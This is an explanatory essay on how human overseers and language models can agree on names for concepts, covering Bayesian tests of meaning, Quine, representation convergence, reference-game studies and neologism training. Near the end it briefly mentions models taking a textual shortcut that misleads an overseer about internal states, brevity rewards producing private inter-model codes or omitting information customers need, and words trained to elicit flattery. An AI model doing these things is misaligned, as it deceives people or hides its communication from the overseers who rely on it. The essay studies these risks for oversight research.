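Suppose an overseer and a model have been sorting comments on school essays and have come to call some of them "velvety". By this the model might mean "flattering" or "warm", and the overseer has no reason to favour either. In each round she shows it two comments, and it picks the velvety one. With only two possible meanings, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

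$$\frac{P(\text{flattering} \mid \text{pick})}{P(\text{warm} \mid \text{pick})} = \frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{warm})} \times \frac{P(\text{pick} \mid \text{flattering})}{P(\text{pick} \mid \text{warm})}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much better one meaning predicted the pick than the other did.

In most rounds, one comment is both flattering and warm, and the other is neither. Both meanings predict the same pick, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds are still even after 1,000 correct picks. Those picks show that "velvety" doesn't mean "long" or "about spelling", but they don't help decide between "flattering" and "warm".

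Now she shows the model a comment that is flattering but cool, such as "This is an essay of unusual maturity", and one that is warm but not flattering, such as "I know how hard you worked, and I'm sorry the ending still doesn't come off". If the model picks the wrong comment 10% of the time, then picking the flattering one moves the odds to 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, in favour of "flattering". A second such pick raises them to 81 to 1.

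An overseer who doesn't think of this test has to wait for a case where the two meanings differ. If they differ on 5% of ordinary cases, the chance of seeing no such case among $n$ random ones is $0.95^n$. This first drops below 5% at $n = 59$, so she needs 59 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one where they differ. If the meanings differ on only 1% of cases, she needs 299.

She may also fail to notice it. With a 10% error rate, a model that shares her meaning will make about six mistakes in 59 rounds, and a model with the other meaning will make about eight. She couldn't tell these apart by the score, so she would have to look at which comments the model got wrong.

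It may be unclear whether a wrong pick in a naming game is a mistake or a different use of the word. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to neural networks. If a horse in poor light sets off the same brain state as a dog, the state might stand for dogs and have misfired, or it might stand for dogs and badly lit horses. A record of what sets it off fits both descriptions. Similarly, a model that calls a stiff thank-you note "velvety" may have misapplied the word, or it may be using it to mean something like politeness.

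### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The overseer could separate "flattering" from "warm" because she had thought of both. Quine argued that there are always other possible meanings, some of which fit every answer a speaker could give. He imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, and a man says "gavagai". She writes down "rabbit" and starts to check. He says yes when she points at another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", and no when she points at an owl.

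*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the speaker's answers fit "undetached rabbit part" as well as "rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. The linguist couldn't settle the question by pointing to the ear, then the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The phrase she has translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then he would say yes under either translation. Quine thought that the only facts about meaning are facts about how people behave, and since these fit several translations, he concluded that there is no fact about which one is right.

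*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who try to interpret an opaque AI system to Quine's translator. But an overseer doesn't have to solve all of Quine's problem. Quine accepted that translation works in practice, and that it is sensible for a translator to choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier. If two meanings would lead a model to do the same things in every possible case, it makes no practical difference which one the model has.

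The danger is that two meanings can agree on every example so far and differ on later ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue", which applies to green things up to a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Before that date, every green thing anyone has seen is also grue. Similarly, "velvety" might pick out flattery in comments on essays and something else in medical advice, and testing it only on essays would never reveal the difference.

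One reply to Quine is to keep devising better tests. Gareth Evans and Fodor both developed versions of the question about the ear and the foot. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that someone can always rework the rival translation to fit the new answers. But each reworking makes the rival translation more complicated and less natural. That is progress for an overseer, provided that meanings that seem unnatural to her are also unlikely in the model.

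Another reply is that researchers can look inside the model, whereas Quine's translator couldn't look inside the speaker. In an interchange intervention, a researcher copies part of the model's activations from one text into its processing of another, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the proposed meaning is right. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes this as a test of whether parts of a network have the effects required by a researcher's account of them. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude was such a test. For "velvety", the researcher could copy the candidate pattern from a cool, flattering comment and use it to replace the corresponding pattern while the model reads a warm, unflattering one. If the pattern stands for flattery, the model should now treat the second comment as flattering. Landau and Keren also recommend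 looking at how the rest of the system uses a state, which can help distinguish a mistake from a different meaning.

But several accounts can pass such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports more than one valid description of how networks compute simple logic gates, even when the networks had random settings that happened to produce a gate. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), it is hard to see what more an explanation of one fixed behaviour would need. A claim about an ability, however, also has to predict what happens on new versions of the task, and overseers need a shared word to meet this stricter standard.

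Lewis's own answer was that some meanings are better candidates than others from the start. Green things are alike in a way that grue things aren't, so "green" should mean green unless something shows otherwise. In the calculation about "velvety", this means starting with very uneven odds. If someone begins at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "rabbit" over "rabbit part", it hardly matters that no test separates the two. People can start this way with one another because they find much the same things worth naming. Before an overseer can do so with a model, she has to know whether the categories that are natural to her are also natural to the model.

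### Do people and models start with the same concepts?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They expect neural networks to become more alike as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from pictures, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2021, is more directly about concepts. Most details of a thing, such as the position of each molecule in a gas, make no difference to anything far away from it. Wentworth expects very different minds to learn the same summaries of the details that do, such as the gas's temperature. If either hypothesis is right, people and models may share many concepts before they communicate.

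*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while noting that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. Researchers in other recent studies are less sure how far it goes. A common test uses 1,024 captioned pictures. Researchers give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, then list the ten items that each model places nearest to a given one. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the two lists shared 1.35 items on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. When they searched among 15 million items, the lists shared an average of only 0.08.

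Koepke and colleagues explain the drop with the example of a car. In a small collection, the car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, and both models find it. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

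In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether larger models really are more alike or only score that way. Some measures give higher similarity scores to models with longer activations, even if the models have nothing in common. Models with more layers also give researchers more chances to find a match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, which showed what scores arise by chance, and then corrected the real scores. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and one measure of its overall similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours, meaning items that both models place near each other, stayed near 0.85. Better language models do seem to share more neighbours with image models, but there is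 much less evidence that the distances between all the items are also more similar.

These studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strictness, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours and still differ on distances. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop at 15 million items to the measure, since the ten nearest items in a huge collection are much closer than the ten nearest in a small one. They also found that correcting for chance can remove a trend when researchers take the best match over all layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They regard full convergence as an open question.

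All of this compares models with other models, which could share concepts that people don't have. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared models with people in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten qualities, such as how strongly a word relates to space, time or emotion. On eight of the ten qualities, the models that the researchers ranked as larger matched people's ratings more closely. The match did not clearly improve for emotion or for animacy, which is roughly how alive something is.

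The researchers then used the ratings to analyse brain recordings from a storyteller and 22 listeners. People's and models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about equally well overall, with the largest differences on animacy, emotion and social content. These models are now old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap. Hong and colleagues also cite 2025 studies in which models had trouble with the parts of meaning that come from the senses and movement, and in which training on images helped.

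A model can also give the same answers as people without sorting things as they do. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' judgements of sentences, including ones with sarcasm or slang. In its first study, models matched people's ratings fairly well but were much worse at matching which sentences people treated as similar. The second study found better agreement on sarcasm and slang, but people still agreed more with one another than with the models.

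Humans and models probably share enough concepts to rule out strange interpretations, such as taking "rabbit" to mean "rabbit parts". If a model calls hundreds of kind and complimentary comments "velvety", an overseer can reasonably assume that the word has something to do with their tone. But it could mean "flattering" or "warm", which are similar and both concern feelings and social life, where the evidence that humans and models share concepts is weakest. Researchers have already made this kind of mistake with a steering vector for "evil" that behaved more like one for dread. For such pairs, the overseer should start by treating the two meanings as roughly equally likely, then look for cases where they differ.

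## Do language models settle on shared names with a partner?

In 2024, language models could follow a partner's shortened names but did not shorten their own. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models that accept pictures as well as text, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. It used recorded games in which one person had described the same four similar photographs to another, six times each. To test listening, it gave each model the describer's messages in order and had the model pick a photograph after each one. GPT-4 improved over the game much as people do. The other models improved less, or only in simplified versions of the game.

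In the speaking test, each model was the director and GPT-4 did the picking. Without instructions about length, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. The other two models mostly repeated their earlier messages and did not correct them when GPT-4 chose wrongly.

Hua and Artzi then gave the models increasingly explicit instructions. When told to shorten their messages, the three stronger models did so but kept introducing new words, so the listener had to work out each phrase afresh. These models behaved like people only when also told to reuse words from earlier messages and to keep a name once it could get no shorter. Those instructions described the expected result almost completely, and Hua and Artzi doubt that they would help in any other kind of conversation.

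### Can the models see the figures?

In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025), five newer models played the tangram game with copies of themselves. Pairs of people had improved from 78% correct to 96% over six rounds. The models stayed between 10% and 30%, although they could read the whole conversation and reports of their accuracy. Oddly, the directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate.

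The matchers may simply have been bad at seeing what a silhouette looks like. A matcher that can't see a skater in a figure will have trouble learning the name "ice skater", even if it is good at cooperating. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) tested six programs that score how well a picture fits a text. Given a person's first description of a tangram, the programs picked the right one of twelve 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. These programs are much simpler than the models Zhao and Conwell tested, so the result is only weak evidence about those models.

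Photographs avoid much of this problem. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, Inan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players chat to find out which photographs they both have. Pairs of models scored nearly as well as pairs of people. But all three models differed from people on at least three of four measures of the conversation, such as its efficiency and whether the partners adopted each other's words. People sent many short messages, while the models exchanged a few long explanations.

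### Forty-five pairs of GPT-5

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for a model that could play the tangram game well, so that trouble interpreting the images wouldn't decide the result. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5 and compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with 42 human pairs from an older collection of recorded games.

Both players saw a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, and the director also saw which one was the target. A correct guess earned a point, and the players then swapped roles. A wrong guess lost two points, and the players tried again. People chose a piece by clicking on it, but a model can't click, so the researchers put a two-letter tag on each piece and the matcher answered with the tag. If the director mentioned a tag, the session ended.

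Models succeeded in 95.03% of rounds and people in 99.79%, but people shortened their descriptions much more. Late in their sessions, people used only about 30% as many content words (nouns, verbs and the like) per round as at the start, while the models stayed near 90%. People ended up with names such as "the batman", while a model would still call a piece a lime-green crown with three prongs on a wide, low rectangle with a notch. People also needed fewer messages per correct guess as they went on, with 3.9 in the first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session. The models took two throughout.

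The models' failures came mostly late in their sessions, which may be because each failure ended its session. All 45 sessions ended because a director mentioned a tag, and exactly 45 of the models' 905 rounds failed, so these are likely the same rounds. Wang and colleagues instead take the late failures as a sign that the models made poor use of earlier rounds.

### Sham partners

The two models in a pair used many of the same words, which might suggest that they had agreed on names. But any two speakers who describe the same shape will share some words, and two copies of one model will share a great many. To find out how much of the overlap came from the conversation, Wang and colleagues built sham pairs out of people, or models, that had never talked to each other:

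1. Take a round in which pair A identified a certain piece.
2. Look through the rounds of another pair, B, for one with the same target at nearly the same point in the game, at most two rounds earlier or later. For people, a piece of the same shape is enough, whatever its colour or size.
3. If possible, choose a round that also had a similar number of messages and the same outcome. If there is none, drop these two conditions one after the other.
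4. Treat the two rounds as if they came from one conversation, and do the same for the rest of A's rounds, using each of B's rounds only once.
5. Compare the possible partners for A by a score that adds up over all the matched rounds, keep the one with the highest total, and move on to the next pair.
6. Measure the overlap in words in the same way for real and sham pairs.

Both players in a sham pair have practised with the piece and are at about the same stage of the game, but each practised with someone else. If real partners share words because they agreed on them, sham pairs should overlap less than real pairs, whereas the overlap should be the same if the shared words are just how anyone like them would describe the piece.

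Among people, about one message in five between real partners contained an expression that both of them used, while hardly any did in the sham pairs. The 21 sham human pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total. For the models, the proportion of messages with a shared expression was almost the same with real partners (0.979) as with sham ones (0.982).

Those two figures are so close to 1 that they could hardly have differed much. The models' messages were on average about eight times as long as people's, and a message that long is almost certain to contain some shared expression. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted how often shared expressions occurred in each round, and found them slightly more often in the real model pairs than in the sham ones in the middle of the game. So the conversation probably had some effect on the models' words, though far less than on people's.

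Wang and colleagues list several limits. They tested one model, and all the model pairs saw boards from the same human session. The people spoke and the models typed. Because sessions stopped at the first mistake, the models came to each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, so they had less chance to shorten their descriptions. This matters less than it seems, because people had cut their descriptions by 47% the second time a piece came up, and the models by only 4%. The instructions also didn't ask anyone to be brief, and models, unlike people, don't save themselves effort by saying less.

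A word that every copy of a model used in the same way would be better for an overseer than a name that belongs to one pair. The sham pairs matter to her because they show how little a shared vocabulary proves about what happened in a conversation. Suppose she and a model both call certain comments "warm and encouraging" after an hour of discussion. If the model would have used the same words with a stranger, which she can check by asking a fresh copy, the discussion has settled nothing about what the model means by them.

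### When one partner is a person

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 89 pairs, covering all four combinations of person and GPT-5.2 as director and matcher. The director had pictures of 12 baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had to put the same pictures in that order, choosing from 16. The partners could type as much as they liked, and each pair did the task four times with the same baskets. Baskets, like tangrams, have no obvious individual names, and one pair of people ended up calling one basket the "scary rodent".

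Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and ten tangrams in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. The players swapped roles after every turn, and both saw the correct tangram after each choice. Each tangram appeared once in each of five blocks.

| Pair | Zeng and colleagues: accuracy, first to last round | Jones and colleagues: accuracy, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% to over 90% | 81% to 93% |
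| Two models | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |
| Person and model | Person directing: lowest start of all, no improvement. Model directing: 85% at first, then about 15 points lower each round | 54% to about 70% |

Pairs of a person and a model did badly in both studies. In the basket game, people who directed a model had to write far more than people who directed a person. When the model directed, some people began by asking questions and then seemed to give up. The model also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. It sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so part of the steep fall in accuracy had little to do with names.

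Jones and colleagues found that people and GPT-5 describe tangrams differently. In pairs of people, 68% of descriptions used only a comparison, such as "the ice skater". In pairs of models, 5% did, and most of the rest described the figure's geometry, either alone or with a comparison. Directors were more likely to keep their wording for a figure if it had worked the last time, except when GPT-5 was directing a human matcher. In that case, its wording changed about as much after a success as after a failure.

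The difference might have been only a matter of style, so Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 new instructions to use comparisons, keep messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as a person's, and it tended to keep wording that had worked. Accuracy rose a little but stayed far below that of two people playing together. With the same instructions, two copies of GPT-5 settled on short names and used them accurately. So GPT-5 could agree on short names with a partner, but it had much more trouble doing so with a person.

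Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. If GPT-5 sees a dancer where a person sees a teapot, "the dancer" will identify the figure well for another copy of GPT-5 but poorly for the person. Their experiment didn't test this directly, but the idea fits the evidence that people and models share broad categories and differ in the details. If so, experiments that pair two models are a poor substitute for experiments that pair an overseer with a model.

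People in these games didn't always notice that something was wrong with their partner. With the new instructions, 59% of Jones and colleagues' participants thought GPT-5 was human, about the rate expected from guessing, even though they and GPT-5 understood each other much less often than two people did. An overseer may likewise take a natural conversation as a sign that they and the model understand each other.

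### Adopting the model's names

A person can also end a disagreement about names by giving in. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to rebuild it from instructions, choosing from 24 pieces. The same four pieces appeared in four puzzles, so naming them would have helped.

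Pairs didn't get more accurate over the four puzzles, and the two partners shared few phrases for the pieces, a number that shrank over time. The clearest shared names were the piece numbers, which came from the software. The model had to include a piece's number in the command to move it, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. People began to use them too, in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". Some asked the model for a list of the numbers, and others tried to remember them.

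These numbers worked as names because each one referred to exactly one piece, and anyone could check which piece it was. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoders also refer to features by number, which is enough for some purposes. But an overseer mainly wants a word to indicate which new cases it covers, and a number doesn't do that.

Half the pairs had a shared view, in which the partner giving instructions received a picture of the other's progress. The other half had only the messages and solved fewer puzzles. In earlier studies, pairs of people without a shared view had talked more to make up for it. Here the partners asked for less clarification and made fewer corrections. In one exchange, a person asked "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. Even with a shared view, the model didn't always retain corrections. One person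 told it to turn a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat this when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

Talking about a model's activations is more like the version without a shared view, because the overseer can't see what the model is describing. If GPT-4.1 is typical, she can't count on the model to check more when she lacks that view. Models check too little partly because they tend to assume they have been understood.

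Working with a person may still make a model's vocabulary more human-like. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) cites an experiment with artificial languages by Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Vocabularies that people and language models developed together could be more like human ones than those that models developed among themselves.

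### Why pairs of models improve in one study and get worse in another

With two models playing, accuracy rose to 99% in Jones and colleagues' game but fell to 77% in Zeng and colleagues' basket game. Jones and colleagues point out that their players took turns as director, while one player directed throughout the basket game. A model that alternates between directing and matching also sees its partner's descriptions and can copy them.

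The basket game also required more than naming. The director had to work through a list of 12 in a new order each round, and GPT-5.2 sometimes lost its place. In the tangram game, the screen showed which figure to describe next.

The studies also differ in how much the models could reason before answering. Zeng and colleagues turned GPT-5.2's reasoning off to keep the conversation quick. Jones and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning to low, and Wang and colleagues set it to high. When Zeng and colleagues later let pairs of GPT-5.2 reason, accuracy in the last round was 92% at the low and medium settings and 100% at the high one. They see no evidence of growing common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But accuracy started at 92% or more, so it had little room to rise, and it no longer collapsed. They ran each setting only once or twice, so the results suggest only that the lack of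 reasoning may have caused the collapse.

Jones and colleagues argue that two copies of GPT-5 must have built up something together, since they began at 56% and ended at 99%. This also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who say that their pairs of GPT-5 formed no agreements of their own. Both can be right, because a matcher that learns which figure a description referred to last time will do better when it hears the description again, and it would do just as well if the description came from another copy of the same director. Jones and colleagues never changed partners partway through, so their results can't show whether the names were specific to the pair.

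The studies otherwise agree that pairs of models hardly shortened their descriptions without special instructions. In Jones and colleagues' game, the models' descriptions went from 58 words to 56, while people's went from 20 to 6. The studies also agree that a person paired with a model did worse than two people.

The newest models tested in these studies were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all came out in late 2025. The last two appeared only in a few extra games, in which Zeng and colleagues paired models from different companies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro began at 83% or 92%, depending on which of them directed, and ended at 50% in both cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% or 63%, again depending on which of them directed. There were too few games for the exact figures to mean much. Still, if models from different companies have as much trouble with each other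 as with people, identical copies probably succeed because they are identical. Models have improved a great deal since, and newer ones may do better on these tasks.

### Rewarding the shortest description that works

Models can learn to shorten their names without seeing any examples of people doing it. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a mid-sized open model, Gemma 3 12B, on games between a speaker model and a listener model. There were four pictures, and each came up five times. At every turn the speaker wrote four different descriptions of the target, and the listener made a guess from each. The researchers then picked out the best attempt:

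$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in V,\ l(t) = c} |u(t)|$$

$V$ is the set of four attempts, $u(t)$ is the description in attempt $t$, and $|u(t)|$ is the number of words in it. The target is $c$, and $l(t)$ is the picture the listener chose. $t^*$ is the attempt with the shortest description that led the listener to the target. They paired it with each attempt that failed or had a longer description, and trained the speaker to make the better description in each pair more likely.

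Suppose that two of the four photographs show dogs, and the target is the dog with a red ball. In the first round, the speaker tries "the dog", "animal outdoors", "dog with red ball" and "brown dog running on sand with a red ball". The first two fail because they don't identify which dog. The other two work, and "dog with red ball" wins because it is shorter. By the fourth round, the listener has seen that description several times, so "red ball" is enough and wins instead. The shortest description that works gets shorter as the listener sees more rounds, even though the training never compares one round with another.

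Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as listeners. With photographs, the trained model shortened its messages by 41% over the game, while its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. By the end, people responded faster to this model than to versions without the training. The model increasingly reused its earlier words and, like people, dropped mostly small words such as "the" and "with".

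The reward has to include both success and brevity. When the researchers rewarded success alone, they compared only descriptions that worked with descriptions that failed. They never compared "dog with red ball" with the longer version, so training didn't discourage the extra words. The resulting model was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by a further 7% over the game. When they rewarded brevity alone, "the dog" scored higher than "dog with red ball" even though the listener had to guess. In tests with GPT-5-mini as the listener, accuracy with photographs dropped almost to chance (one in four).

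Ordinary chatbot training may resemble the version that rewards only success, because the people who rate answers want them to be helpful and complete, and training on their ratings tends to make answers longer. If so, the long descriptions in the other studies reflect how companies have trained their models more than what the models can do.

In the tangram version, the untrained model couldn't write distinct descriptions for different tangrams, so Vaduguru and colleagues first trained the part of it that processes images on descriptions written by people. They used only single descriptions, not repeated games, so that the model couldn't learn from this data how names shorten over time.

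Their results look better than those of Jones and colleagues, whose instructions made GPT-5 brief without making it much easier to understand. But the trained model only played the speaker, so it learned to find short names that people could follow and never had to take up a name that a person proposed. An overseer would need a model that can do both. The listener game was also easier, with four pictures instead of ten.

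People don't always settle on names either. When Vaduguru and colleagues used human directors for comparison, 9 of 30 describing photographs and 6 of 12 describing tangrams kept changing their words until the end of the game. Listeners responded more slowly to these directors.

Outside such games, brevity can leave out information the listener needs. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a product and omits something important because the customer will buy it sooner that way. In the game, the speaker and the listener want the same thing, and the listener only needs to pick the right picture. An overseer usually wants more information than the shortest message that gets her to agree. The same reward could also favour a private code between two models trained together if people didn't need to understand them.

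One could keep a record of names outside the model instead of training the model to keep to them. Bingham proposes a program with three lists: names the partners have agreed on, names they are still negotiating, and names they have ruled out. Each new description moves entries between lists, and anybody can read the lists and object. So far the program has only processed old recordings of the tangram game, and its first choice from a single description was right about 42% of the time. But the record doesn't depend on how well the program recognizes the figures. An overseer could keep three such lists for words about a model's internal states, along with the cases that led to each decision.

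### From pictures to internal states

In all these games, the partners named pictures, not patterns in a model's own activations. Learning to call a silhouette "the ice skater" shows that a model can connect a phrase with something it was given to look at, but not that it can detect one of its own internal states or that what it writes about such a state depends on that state.

Poor results with tangrams don't carry over directly to internal states either. A model that fails because it sees silhouettes badly might do better with its own states, which it doesn't need to see. The trials with the pain pattern suggest that it might instead do worse, because the model's choices changed but its reports did not mention pain.

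Vaduguru and colleagues had to prevent their listener model from taking a shortcut. If each picture kept the same letter throughout the game, the listener could repeat the letter that had gone with a phrase before, without using the pictures. They prevented this by showing the pictures a second time in a new order. A model in conversation with an overseer could take the same shortcut when naming its internal states, and this would be harder to spot. If the overseer has told it that three of its earlier answers were "velvety", it can call similar answers velvety by comparing the texts, without drawing on the internal pattern she meant to name. An interchange intervention, which changes the pattern but not the text, would show whether this is happening.

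As in the games between people, nobody asked the partners to apply a name to something new. The names also lasted only as long as the conversation. Each model kept track of them through the earlier messages in its input, so a new copy without those messages would have no record of them.

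## Can a model be taught a new word and then say what it means?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to teach models words that last beyond a single conversation. They add a new word, or neologism, to a model's vocabulary and train the word to stand for a concept. Then they ask the model what the word means.

### Why invent words?

Hewitt and colleagues think familiar words mislead researchers, and would mark a model's version of "sentiment" with a small M. People hope to find human-like ideas in a network, and a familiar label makes it easy to believe they have. A new word has no earlier meaning, so its users are more likely to remember that they still have to find out what it covers.

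They also think that new words would settle at a useful level of detail, as words in ordinary language do. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because it would almost never apply again. "Thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. The words that survive fall in between, from the fairly precise "doomscrolling" to the vaguer "vibe". A full record of a model's calculations is too specific, like a word for the position of the chairs. The fact that the chess program AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is interesting but too general to help anyone control the program.

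A new word can only remind people to be careful. Somebody still has to choose the examples that define it, usually with a human concept in mind.

### Would ordinary words do?

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing English words may be able to describe any concept a person could understand, but the description could be very long. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

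This reply shows that new words are convenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. If a paragraph of English worked as well as the new word, an overseer could read it once and then use any short label she liked.

There is some evidence that naming a skill can help a model use it more than defining it does, but probably only if the model has seen the name in use often enough. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three examples of a logical operation on short strings of ones and zeros, and asked them to apply it to another string. For XOR, adding the operation's name improved accuracy more than adding a definition. For the related operation XNOR, neither helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text.

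Other critics would rather have a complete map of a model's circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out each step. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this won't scale to large models, and that a map isn't enough anyway. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't really understand the worm. The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers can read every number in a network and run it again with any of them changed. A better reply is that an overseer can't do much with a map of a million circuits unless they have names she understands.

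But a word alone doesn't show how the model produces a behaviour, so an overseer also needs to study the model's circuits. The overseer who named "glow" discovered that it wasn't the cause of flattery only when she changed the model's activations.

Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will come to share human concepts automatically, although the evidence on this is mixed.

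### Teaching one word

The same three researchers and Oyvind Tafjord then tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, work with a token's embedding, the list of numbers that a model starts from. A new word needs only a new embedding. For a word that stands for flattery, the method goes like this:

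1. Add a token to the vocabulary and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. Freeze everything else in the model. Any prompt without the new word will then get exactly the same treatment as before.
3. Take 700 varied questions and add a request to each: "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
4. Pair each question with a chosen answer, which flatters the user, and a rejected answer, which is what the model would normally write. A stronger model writes the chosen answers. With three samples per question, this makes 2,100 examples.
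5. Adjust the new embedding in small steps so that the request makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

At no point does anyone tell the model that the word means "flattering".

The adjustments in the last step reduce a quantity called the loss. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and explain what each part of the loss does. Let $x$ be the question with its request, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer now, and $p_0$ the probability it gave before training. The change for each answer is

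$$g_c = \log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p_0(y_c \mid x), \qquad g_r = \log p(y_r \mid x) - \log p_0(y_r \mid x)$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_c - g_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_c\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so each part of the loss is small when its $z$ is large and positive. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change, and Park and colleagues set it to 0.2.

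Before training, both changes are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected answer's by 5, the loss falls to 0.18. If training instead lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 25, the gap between the changes is still 15, so the first part of the loss is just as small. But the second part is now large, and the loss rises to 2.18. Without the second part, training could reduce the loss by making chosen answers less likely, as long as the log-probability of rejected answers fell further.

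The new words worked noticeably less well when Hewitt and colleagues trained only on the chosen answers, without comparing them with rejected ones.

### How well the words worked

Hewitt and colleagues scored each word by how much it closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers. For flattery, Gemma's normal answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the training answers 8.5. The new word closed 103% of this gap, which puts Gemma's answers with the word at about 8.7.

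The table gives the percentage of the gap closed on 100 new questions. It also shows how well the model's own descriptions of each word worked in its place.

| What the word stood for | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
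| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

Scores above 100% raise the averages, although a description isn't better for making answers more wrong than the training examples. If each score were capped at 100%, the new words would average 90% and the long descriptions 78%.

Training a word on one fixed request limits what it can do. When Hewitt and colleagues combined two of their words in a request, they closed 52% of the gap on average. Training the words with more varied requests raised this to 76%. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of the gap alone, but only 23% when used with a word for short answers. Berthon and colleagues trained each word on tasks that mixed its skill with many others, and found that words trained separately could then work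 together. This supports the hope that new words will combine as ordinary ones do, as long as they are trained in varied contexts.

Most of these concepts were human ones from the start. For instance, Hewitt and colleagues got the flattering answers by telling another model, in English, to flatter the user as much as possible, so it is not very surprising that English could describe the result.

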